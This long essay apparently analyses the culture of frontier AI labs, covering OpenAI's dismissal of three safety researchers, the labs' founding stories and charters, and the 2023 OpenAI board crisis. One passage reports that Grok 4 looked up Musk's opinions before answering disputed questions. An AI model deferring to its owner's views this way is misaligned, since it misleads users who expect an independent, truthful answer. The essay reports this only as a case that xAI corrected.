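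On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report confused. Within weeks OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at 2 p.m.

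Each of them describes a different explanation:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him because of the way he had communicated with METR. A guard then took his badge and walked him out, according to The Indian Express (2026).
- Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that the company thought he had leaked its secrets. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, quotes his reply: "I never shared company IP."
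- Wang says that OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email. She wrote that the company had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, and that the inbox stayed mixed in with her own on her phone. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and immediately told the executive, according to Financial Express.

All three say OpenAI gave them no written explanation.

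On 8 October the fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, it recommended that OpenAI preserve monitorability, let its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere, and keep its promise to embed outside auditors. The letter also asked the company to spell out how staff may work with outside organisations.

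OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found that the three broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. The company said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith, and agreed with the recommendations. It added that it usually keeps employment matters private. It later told NPR that the researchers had broken its policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

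### Where the accounts conflict

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did they give confidential information to outsiders? | No | They mishandled sensitive information; no details published |
| Could they talk to Greenblatt on Signal? | Contact with him was part of their work, and disappearing messages are good security practice | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals |
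| Was Wang's access to the inbox an offence? | OpenAI gave it to her and failed to remove it | It had no problem with the access itself |
| Did their views on safety play a part? | Yes | No |

Both sides agree that OpenAI was looking for a leak, that some of the researchers used Signal, and that outside assessors are a good idea. They disagree about less than the publicity suggests. The researchers deny being the source for The Information, and Greenblatt denies leaking to it. In its published statements, OpenAI accuses the researchers of mishandling information but not of being that source.

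Both sides could be sincere about the central question. Balesni says he had authorisation to speak to Greenblatt and removed the company's secrets from his proposal before sharing it. But he decided what counted as a secret, and OpenAI may think that what remained still revealed too much. Their letter says that the company was writing its rules for such contacts during the inquiry. If so, someone could break a rule in good faith, which is the kind of mistake OpenAI says it forgives. The disappearing messages make this hard to settle, because investigators cannot read them and the researchers cannot produce them to clear themselves.

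OpenAI's account is weakest on Wang. If the company did not object to her having access, it must object to how she used that access or to something it has not mentioned, and she says she reported her mistake herself. OpenAI's refusal to explain is weaker evidence against it. A company may stay quiet because it has no good reason for a dismissal, but also because the reason would expose a colleague, a secret or an unfinished leak inquiry.

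According to Financial Express, the letter also says that board members and executives had supported Balesni's work on monitorability. This helps OpenAI's case a little, since it would be odd to dismiss someone for a project his superiors backed. It could also mean that support from some leaders does not protect an employee from others.

### What has come out since

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about the dismissals on 29 October, with 11 sets of questions to be answered by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed staff had shared and with whom, whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether it would promise not to fire staff who share safety information.

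Their letter also cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go quickly so that the models could ship on time. If that is accurate, those employees learned that a warning through the proper channel would not slow a launch, whether or not they kept their jobs.

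In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the company's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An allegation is not evidence, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and make its managers testify under oath, and either might show how it treats staff who object.

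The researchers' most specific fear was that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to stop working with METR, but it has not done so. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, lists METR as one of four assessors, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week project covering the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. This is roughly what OpenAI said on 9 October it would do.

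The access is narrower than Altman promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be less extensive than METR had proposed. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.) According to NPR, Korbak called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

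Thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that its terms bar it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule protects the public from gossip, but it also means that an employee who tells an assessor something embarrassing, and has no documents to prove it, depends on the company to confirm it.

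Anthropic reached a different agreement with METR in October, and told its employees to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, such as the design of Anthropic's models. Both companies are protecting the same kind of secret. An Anthropic employee can read a list of prohibited topics, but an OpenAI employee first has to find out whether she is on the list of people allowed to talk.

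### Why a dismissal can silence colleagues whatever the reason

Suppose a safety researcher at OpenAI thinks there is a 75% chance that the company told the truth about the dismissals. She thinks that if it didn't, speaking frankly to outsiders carries a 20% risk of losing her job. If it did, she still has a 4% risk of losing her job by accidentally breaking a rule, because she doesn't know exactly what her colleagues did wrong. Her overall risk is 25% of 20% plus 75% of 4%, or 8%. If she has $2 million in shares still to come, about the average that OpenAI's British staff received in 2025, speaking frankly costs her $160,000 on average. These probabilities are invented, but the example shows that someone who mostly believes the company can still have a strong reason to keep quiet.

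The example also suggests that clear rules, which the letter asked for, would remove most of the 4% risk. The other risk is harder for OpenAI to reduce. Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi) argues in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI would have said it welcomes open discussion whether or not it did, so staff can learn little from hearing it. He thinks that to convince them, the company has to do something that would hurt it if it were not sincere. It could, for instance, let an independent lawyer read the investigation file and report whether the evidence supports the stated reason, or promote somebody who has publicly criticised it.

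A company that dismisses someone for leaking wants other staff to be afraid to leak. The dismissal causes trouble when colleagues cannot tell what is forbidden. Asking people to unlock their personal phones probably made more people at OpenAI afraid, since anyone there who had ever discussed work on Signal could imagine being called into the same meeting.

### Did OpenAI's staff go quiet?

Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the claim, and people who are not afraid have less reason to contact him. Still, the fear he describes is specific, and Wang shares his concern. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports her fear that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

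Mowshowitz noticed that current OpenAI employees had not commented publicly, while several who had left spoke freely. Pamela Mishkin, a former employee, warned staff at every lab that they could lose their jobs at any moment. Korbak's account could explain the silence inside OpenAI. Employees may also have stayed quiet because they did not know the facts, or because they trusted the investigation and did not want to attack three well-liked colleagues in public.

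Google's staff reacted very differently in 2020, when thousands of them signed a protest while still working there. They may have been less afraid, but they could also judge the company's reason for themselves, because Gebru's dispute was about a paper that anyone could read. Nobody can do that with an unpublished investigation, so an OpenAI employee who signed a protest would risk finding out later that the company had been right.

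Comparing what named OpenAI staff posted about the company before and after 1 October would be an easy way to test the claim. Shortly before his dismissal, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. As another indicator, the assessors could publish how many employees asked to speak to them and how many OpenAI approved.

### Critics who kept their jobs

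Many of OpenAI's critics stayed. The 394 employees who signed the July letter did not lose their jobs en masse, and the researcher known as Roon has publicly voiced alarm about AI. Balesni wrote while at the company that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. At Anthropic, Evan Hubinger said much the same and still works on safety. So the labs evidently tolerate many warnings about AI from their own staff.

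That tolerance may be less generous than it looks, because the critics mostly said things their chief executives also say. In September Amodei and Altman both endorsed pacing, the idea behind the July letter. General warnings about the technology may even help a lab seem responsible. Giving outsiders the means to check the company's own work is different, and it was central to what Balesni and Korbak did. If OpenAI punished anything besides misconduct, it was more likely this than general warnings, though both men had been doing such work for some time without objection.

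Other critics, such as Jan Leike and David Robinson, waited until they were leaving to speak out. Resigning avoids the risk of dismissal, but it also means that the remaining colleagues rarely see anyone criticise the leaders sharply in public and keep their job, whereas Olsen's engineers saw people argue with him all the time.

### Reporting channels and the law

OpenAI has published a policy on raising concerns that includes an anonymous hotline, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has provided for anonymous reports of violations. Balesni took a less formal route and discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. Nothing public suggests that any of the three used a hotline before their dismissal. A hotline would not have suited them well, because hotlines are built for reports of wrongdoing and the three were mostly arguing for a different policy.

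California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives the strongest protection tailored to these companies. It forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents who report a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief their officers and directors every quarter.

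SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover reports to journalists or to non-profits such as METR and Redwood. It therefore wouldn't protect Korbak's messages to METR on their own, even though OpenAI had appointed him to talk to METR. Balesni might have a better argument, because he raised his concern inside the company, but he would have to show that less readable models posed a specific and substantial danger, which researchers still dispute.

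European law is broader in one respect. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act, and they can protect someone who goes public after the authorities have failed to act or when the danger is imminent. But few people who build frontier models work in the EU. In the United States, employees of listed companies have some further protection when they report suspected fraud against shareholders. A researcher at a listed lab who thinks its prospectus overstates its safeguards may find this protection easier to use than a law about catastrophes, because she would only have to show that she reasonably believed the company had misled investors.

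## What do founders teach by example and through founding stories?

Employees at a frontier lab learn what its founders value partly from how the founders behave at work and partly from stories about how the lab began. Outsiders know the stories much better than the behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI tell nearly the same story, in which the founders had to build advanced AI themselves because somebody less trustworthy would otherwise do it first. Company documents and court records support parts of each story, but all three labs have since made decisions that fit their stories badly.

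### How founders behave in front of staff

Schein thought founders generally know that their own conduct teaches people, and that some use this deliberately. Ken Olsen and other senior executives recorded videotapes of their philosophy for DEC's newcomers, but Olsen's informal habits taught employees more. He drove a small car, dressed informally and spent many hours wandering among employees at every level, because he wanted to play down rank. Sam Steinberg, the Canadian supermarket owner, inspected his stores in minute detail. On holiday he telephoned the office at a set time every day with questions about the whole business, and in semi-retirement he still called daily from thousands of miles away.

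Dario Amodei puts a lot of effort into deliberate teaching. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he probably spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure Anthropic's culture was good. Every two weeks he speaks to the whole company for an hour, working through a three- or four-page document on subjects such as new models, the industry and world politics, and then takes questions. He also writes in a company chat channel, often about worries staff have raised in internal surveys. He said he wanted a reputation for telling the company the truth and avoiding the defensive language companies use in public.

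Schein thought staged occasions like the prepared talk taught less, though its regularity counts in its favour. Staff probably learn more from the questions, because they can see whether Amodei answers an awkward one and how he treats the person who asked it. Outsiders have only his own description, which he gave while comparing Anthropic with unnamed rivals where, he said, people backstab each other. Staff call the talks the "Dario Vision Quest", a name he tried to resist because it sounded as if he were going off to smoke peyote. Their continued use of it gives his account a little support, since it suggests they are presumably not very afraid of him.

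The evidence on Sam Altman comes largely from people who fell out with him. At the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer asked Altman about statements by former colleagues. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, had said that he would tell two people opposite things, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Altman said he had not seen the testimony. If Murati is right, executives who worked with him would have learned to check with each other instead of relying on his private assurances. But she now runs a rival company, and most employees asked for Altman's return when the board removed him in 2023.

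Musk missed the end of the trial because he was on a diplomatic trip to China with Donald Trump, although the judge had ordered him to remain available to testify again. Few people would turn down such a trip, but engineers at xAI could read about his absence and conclude that their founder thinks some rules do not apply to him. His best-known message to staff is a November 2022 email to employees of Twitter, which he later merged into xAI. He gave them about a day to either commit to being "extremely hardcore", with long hours at high intensity, or leave with three months' pay.

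Demis Hassabis has told interviewers that he starts a second working day at about ten at night and continues until around four in the morning. Unlike Musk, he has not asked his staff to do the same, but a researcher who wants to impress him could easily conclude that long hours help.

### Why Schein distrusted stories

Two stories about Olsen show how unreliable stories can be. In one, he sees IBM's personal computer for the first time and asks who would ever want a computer in their home. In the other, he says he would fire the engineer who designed "that piece of junk". Schein, who knew him well, thought people had understood only the second story correctly. Olsen did find the machine inelegant, but his remark about the home was about computers that would control everything in a house, which many people feared at the time. He welcomed having computers at home for work and play. People told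 the story to show that he had failed to foresee home computers, which Schein thought was the opposite of the truth.

Schein had advised Olsen for years and may have wanted to protect his reputation. But it is easy to see why the wrong version spread. DEC did badly in personal computers, and the story of a founder who laughed at them gave people a simple explanation.

Amodei's remark about culture changed in a similar way when it was retold within the month. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Amodei spent "almost half his time" on culture and considered it the most important thing he did each day. Amodei had given a lower figure and called the work "very leveraged", meaning that a little effort has a large effect.

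Joanne Martin and three colleagues gave another reason for caution in 1983. People tell stories to show that their organisation is unique, but the researchers found seven types of story that occurred in almost identical form in many different organisations. In one type, a senior person breaks a rule and a junior employee has to decide whether to enforce it. At IBM, a young security supervisor stopped Tom Watson Jr for being without the right badge, and Watson waited while someone fetched it. At the cosmetics company Revlon, a receptionist told Charles Revson that he could not take away the sign-in sheet, and he fired her. Another type is about how the boss reacts to mistakes. It includes Schein's story of Watson and the executive who had lost millions.

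Martin and her colleagues thought these plots survive because employees everywhere worry about status, security and control. The IBM and Revlon stories have the same plot and opposite endings, so an employee learns more from what the founder did than from the situation.

Stories can also make it harder to object. Geiger and Antonacopoulou concluded in *Narratives and Organizational Dynamics* that an organisation's narratives can reinforce one another and suppress dissent. If staff see their lab as the careful one, a colleague who calls it careless is also attacking the reason many of them joined.

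### The same plot at several labs

| Lab | Founding story | Who tells it | What a newcomer may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A non-profit would keep advanced AI from belonging to Google | Its founders, including Musk, who says the others betrayed it | We have to stay ahead of less trustworthy companies |
| Anthropic | Safety-minded researchers left OpenAI, then held back their first chatbot | Its founders, its prospectus and the press | We can build dangerous technology because we know when to stop |
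| Google DeepMind | The founders sold to Google only after it accepted limits on military use | Its founders and staff who object to military work | Our work comes with conditions |
| xAI | A curious AI that seeks the truth will be safe for people | Musk | The other labs train their models to lie |
| Meta | Researchers publish their work for everyone to use | Its researchers and Mark Zuckerberg | Openness is good for science and for Meta |

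Meta's founding story is about research methods and hardly concerns safety. Its AI lab opened in 2013 under the scientist Yann LeCun, with a promise to publish openly. LeCun, the best-known teller of that story, left around the end of 2025, after Zuckerberg put Alexandr Wang in charge of a separate superintelligence lab.

### OpenAI and its non-profit

Musk traces OpenAI to an argument with Google co-founder Larry Page, who he says called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital minds. Documents from his lawsuit show that the founders were thinking about Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit, and whose staff would earn start-up-style pay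 if the project worked. OpenAI launched as a non-profit that December.

Other documents make the founding story less simple. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to his fellow founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything helped with recruitment in the meantime. Musk replied "Yup". By 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company, which OpenAI says Musk wanted to control. Late that year Greg Brockman wrote in his private journal that it would be a lie to tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit if they became a for-profit company a few months later. OpenAI says Musk's lawyers quoted the journal out of context.

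Musk asked the court for up to $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and a reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to the Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that Musk knew about its plans years earlier. Their evidence included his agreement in 2018 that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit arm to attract large investors, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026).

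The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding purpose. Jurors had to skip that question on the verdict form if they found that the claims were filed too late, according to 宁明亮Seerning. Musk still says that Altman and Brockman stole a charity, and OpenAI's lawyer called the case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". As of August, Musk had not filed a formal appeal, and his claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition were still pending.

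OpenAI's founding story attracted people who cared about it. Miles Brundage, who later led the company's AGI Readiness team, wrote in 2019 that the non-profit status was part of what had drawn him there. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm that year, he was worried, then reassured by the safeguards and by how many colleagues had raised the same concern. He wrote that "ultimately this is a matter of culture", according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. He was relying more on his colleagues than on the legal structure, but most of the people who worked there in 2019 have since left, and those who remain are a small minority.

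A non-profit foundation still controls OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, and its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, so OpenAI can fairly say that it kept the form of its original promise. But Altman's email contained two ideas, and his later conduct has taught staff one of them much better. They have seen him declare an emergency when Google released a better model. There is no comparable known case of him interrupting a product to protect the non-profit's purpose from investors.

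### Anthropic and the chatbot it held back

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020. He has since said that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. Staff could take this as a reason to trust the founders, or as advice to resign when they disagree. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned, writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. The State of AI adds that Anthropic's head of alignment science agreed with him the next day, and that Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, had resigned in February, warning that "the world is in peril".

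The second part of Anthropic's story is that it held back the first version of Claude. In a March 2023 statement on safety, the company wrote that it had trained the model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic began offering Claude to customers once the gap between it and publicly available models was smaller. In 2024, Time presented the delay as a hard decision by Amodei, who feared that an early release would start a dangerous race. He told the magazine he suspected that waiting was the right choice but that "it's not totally clear-cut".

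The dates support the story, but nobody knew how valuable a chatbot would be until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In April 2022 Anthropic had about 40 people, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026), and would have struggled to serve millions of users. So the decision is weaker evidence of what Amodei will give up than it seems when people tell the story today. The decision also failed to prevent the race. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out partly because its leaders had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

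Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in 2026 fits the story well, as does its refusal to let the American government use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That refusal led to a legal fight that Anthropic partly won in August and partly lost in September. Anthropic's weakening of its promise to pause training fits the story badly. A company that tells newcomers it once waited should expect them to ask what would make it wait again.

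Anthropic now also uses its founders' reputation to justify their legal power. In its prospectus, it describes its seven co-founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and gives them 50.1% of the votes on certain matters, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If so, the mission is protected mainly by these people's belief in it, so it matters more that newcomers learn the founding story accurately.

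### DeepMind's conditions for Google

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board and a ban on military uses of their technology. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman described these terms in public. This is the clearest case among the labs of founders using their bargaining power to protect a principle, since they could have sold the company without conditions.

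The safeguards have not lasted well. Google never published the names of the ethics board's members. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the talks had failed. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on national security.

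Hassabis may have honestly changed his mind after eleven years and a war in Europe, but some of his staff had not. About 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter in 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts, and in 2025 the Financial Times reported that roughly 300 in London were trying to join a union, partly because Google had dropped the pledge. They had learned the founders' original lesson and were using it to oppose a founder's new position. Schein warned that leaders cannot control the stories people tell about them, and Hassabis would find it hard to deny this one because he helped to spread it.

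### xAI and the search for truth

Musk announced xAI in July 2023 and gave its purpose as understanding the true nature of the universe. He had already argued that this goal would make an AI safe, because an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy humans, who are an interesting part of it. But interest does not guarantee safety, since people find laboratory mice interesting and still harm them.

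Other decisions make the story harder to believe. In March 2023, less than a month after registering xAI, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He had set xAI up as a benefit corporation, with a legal duty to consider the public good. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had dropped this status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI for putting profit ahead of its mission.

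In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on disputed subjects. xAI said the model had reasoned that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. The company changed the model's instructions to prevent this. The behaviour may have been unintended, but engineers who had heard that their job was to build a truth-seeking machine saw it treat their founder as an authority, and they had to correct it.

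### What charters add

The last of Schein's secondary mechanisms is the charter, which he thought leaders could use to rally staff and remind them of assumptions they should not forget. Anthropic's prospectus is an unusually emphatic example. It uses the phrase "Company Purpose", always capitalized, 42 times in 318 pages, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The company also warns that it may not achieve this purpose, but lawyers require such warnings, so the caveat does not show that its leaders doubt themselves.

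As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance shareholders' interests against a wider good, but it can largely decide for itself how to measure whether it does. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who thinks the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. The legal form could matter then, because a benefit corporation's directors have more freedom to refuse a high offer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors could hardly have refused Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they had thought him a bad owner. The benefit corporation form allows leaders to put the mission first, but staff will learn whether they intend to only when a tempting offer arrives.

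OpenAI's 2018 Charter goes further in one respect by describing a sacrifice. OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. OpenAI's leaders decide whether a rival qualifies, and the company has never announced that it was acting on this clause. Altman's 2026 offer to slow down alongside other labs would be a smaller sacrifice.

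OpenAI also tied the charter to pay, one of Schein's primary mechanisms. The journalist Karen Hao reported in 2020 that pay there depended partly on how well employees had absorbed the mission. Employees at one level were expected to understand and internalise the charter, and those at a higher level to make sure their team's projects were consistent with it. Schein would have expected this to teach more than the text alone. But a manager can more easily judge whether someone talks about the charter than whether they would give up a project because of it.

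Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave. Amodei told Patel that the company trains a model, looks at the results and rewrites the constitution if it is unhappy with them. One advantage of this process is that the staff who revise the constitution have to argue about what its principles mean in particular cases, which rarely happens with a mission statement. However, the constitution sets standards for the model, not for Anthropic's executives.

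Google offers the strongest example of a charter affecting leaders. Its 2004 prospectus prominently featured its motto, "Don't Be Evil". The motto was never legally binding, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it. But in 2018 more than 3,000 employees cited it, along with Google's "unique history", in a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published the pledge on weapons and surveillance that it dropped seven years later.

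## Is it the leaders who make a lab's culture?

The influence of leaders explains the differences between AI labs better than it explains what the labs have in common. OpenAI and Anthropic are both trying to automate their own research, and neither has stopped for longer than a few weeks, although their founders fell out over how to run such a company. The training researchers receive and the competition between companies probably account for much of this similarity. Staff also have some power over their leaders, and a company that doubles in size within a year may be too new to have a single culture.

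### Operators, engineers and executives

In his 1997 article *Three Cultures of Management*, Schein himself argued that much of a company's culture comes from outside it. He asked why companies keep abandoning innovations that work. One of his examples is a product development team at a large car company that learned to report design problems as soon as it noticed them, instead of waiting until it had solutions. When the early reports piled up, senior managers concluded that the team was out of control and ordered it to recover. The team carried on as before and finished well ahead of schedule at considerably lower cost. The managers took the credit for restoring control and disbanded the team.

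Schein blamed such failures on misunderstandings among three groups of people. The last column of the table, which applies his scheme to AI labs, is not his.

| Group | Where they learn their assumptions | What they tend to assume | Likely members at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | On the job, in one company | Rules never cover everything, so people have to trust each other and improvise | Staff on call during tests, security teams |
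| Engineers | Their education, and engineers elsewhere | Puzzles are there to solve, and the best system needs no people | Most researchers |
| Executives | Their careers, and other chief executives | The company is at war with its competitors, and subordinates hide bad news | Chief executives and their deputies |

Schein thought that changing the minds of one company's engineers and executives achieves little, because they look to their peers elsewhere. Their replacements will probably push the company back to where it was.

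Schein's description of engineers fits AI researchers well. He thought engineers liked to design people out of a system, and once overheard two of them agree, during a landing at Seattle, that the plane didn't need its crew. AI researchers are now applying this preference to their own jobs, and no founder had to teach it to them. Kroll and colleagues see something similar across the field. They argue that most AI safety work tries to fix the model, with better training or filters, and neglects the people, incentives and procedures around it. Their evidence comes from the field's methods and past disasters, not from a study of the labs' staff.

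Schein's engineers are an imperfect match for AI researchers, because they also overdesign for safety. An Egyptian airline pilot told Schein that he preferred American planes to Russian ones because the American planes had three back-up systems instead of one or two. According to David Robinson, OpenAI lacks engineers of that kind. Software engineers can usually fix a fault after release, which may be why AI researchers bring with them the taste for automation but not the habit of building in back-ups.

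Researchers bring the habit of discussing unfinished ideas with people at other institutions from their time in universities. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals in October may partly be a clash between this habit and a company's secrecy rules. Sharing a draft proposal with an outside researcher, as Mikita Balesni did, would be normal in a university.

Senior staff also carry assumptions from one lab to another. *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Anthropic had hired co-founders of OpenAI and xAI, as well as Microsoft's president of AI platform.

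However, people with similar educations work at all five labs, so education can't explain why xAI released Grok 4 without a model card when its competitors usually publish one. Schein also thought that executives who rise through the ranks come to see the company mainly in financial terms, while founders can often keep a broader view.

Leaders can also decide whose warnings count. In one crash that Schein describes, the flight engineer had been shouting for several minutes that the plane was running out of fuel, while the pilot circled and tried to fix the landing gear. When researchers recreated the situation in a simulator, pilots took in the warning only if it came from another pilot of equal or higher rank. A lab's chief executive cannot quickly change what researchers learned at university, but he can raise the rank of whoever gives the warning.

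### Would any leader have done the same?

Some of the labs' most criticised decisions came from people who agreed on little else. KIOS's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand* (2026) reports that OpenAI's founders, including Elon Musk, decided they needed a for-profit entity to attract talent and raise enough money. Musk later sued the others over it. The Amodeis left OpenAI and founded another company that depends on investors. When people with such different values all reach the same decision, the cost of building these models explains it better than anyone's character does.

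The same applies to much of what OpenAI did in early 2026. Jacobs's *OpenAI plans to double its workforce as it pivots to enterprise AI* reported figures from the payments company Ramp suggesting that businesses buying AI for the first time were choosing Anthropic three times as often as OpenAI. OpenAI's spokesman called it "insane" to measure market share this way, since large clients don't pay by card. But an OpenAI investor feared the company would end up in a "no man's land" between Google's consumers and Anthropic's business customers. Most chief executives who heard that from an investor would hire more salespeople and tell staff to concentrate on the main products, as OpenAI did.

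Competition also explains why promises to pause weakened at four labs. If only one lab had weakened its promise, outsiders could reasonably have attributed the change to its chief executive. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as committing the company to slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and as warning that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. He puts its commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion, about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. A company with commitments that large has little freedom to slow down, whoever runs it.

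But Anthropic's leaders signed those commitments. Competition and investors explain what leaders do after they decide to compete at the frontier, but explain much less about why they entered the race. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was "asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up. In the same filing, the founders call Anthropic "a deeply values-driven organization", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Their values may well be sincere, but they chose a business in which acting on those values is expensive.

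Leaders' influence is easiest to see where labs under similar pressure acted differently. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract, and Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's pay offers. Even these differences may not be due to leaders alone, because the labs sell to different customers. A company that sells mainly to businesses may gain more from a reputation for caution than one that sells a chatbot to the public.

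### The weekend OpenAI's staff rebelled

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had written the board a memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Another director, Helen Toner, testified in 2026 that the board acted on "a pattern of behavior", including resistance to its oversight, rather than a single cause, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Altman testified that he is honest and trustworthy.

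Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned that evening. On Sunday Altman went to the company's headquarters to negotiate his return, but the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, in his place. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reports that Microsoft's chief executive announced on Monday morning that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join them unless the three directors still holding out resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, the fourth director, signed it too. Altman returned within days, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, left the board.

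In their letter, staff accused the board of telling executives that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). That is a defensible reading of a non-profit's duty, since its directors answer for its purpose and not for the company's survival. Most employees found it absurd because they thought OpenAI would achieve its mission through the company. In Schein's terms, the two sides shared an espoused value but had different basic assumptions, which helps to explain the dispute.

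Schein thought staff judge leaders by the existing culture mainly in mature firms. OpenAI was less than eight years old at the time of the crisis, yet its board could not use its legal power to choose a chief executive. Staff can therefore decide who leads them earlier in a firm's life than Schein expected.

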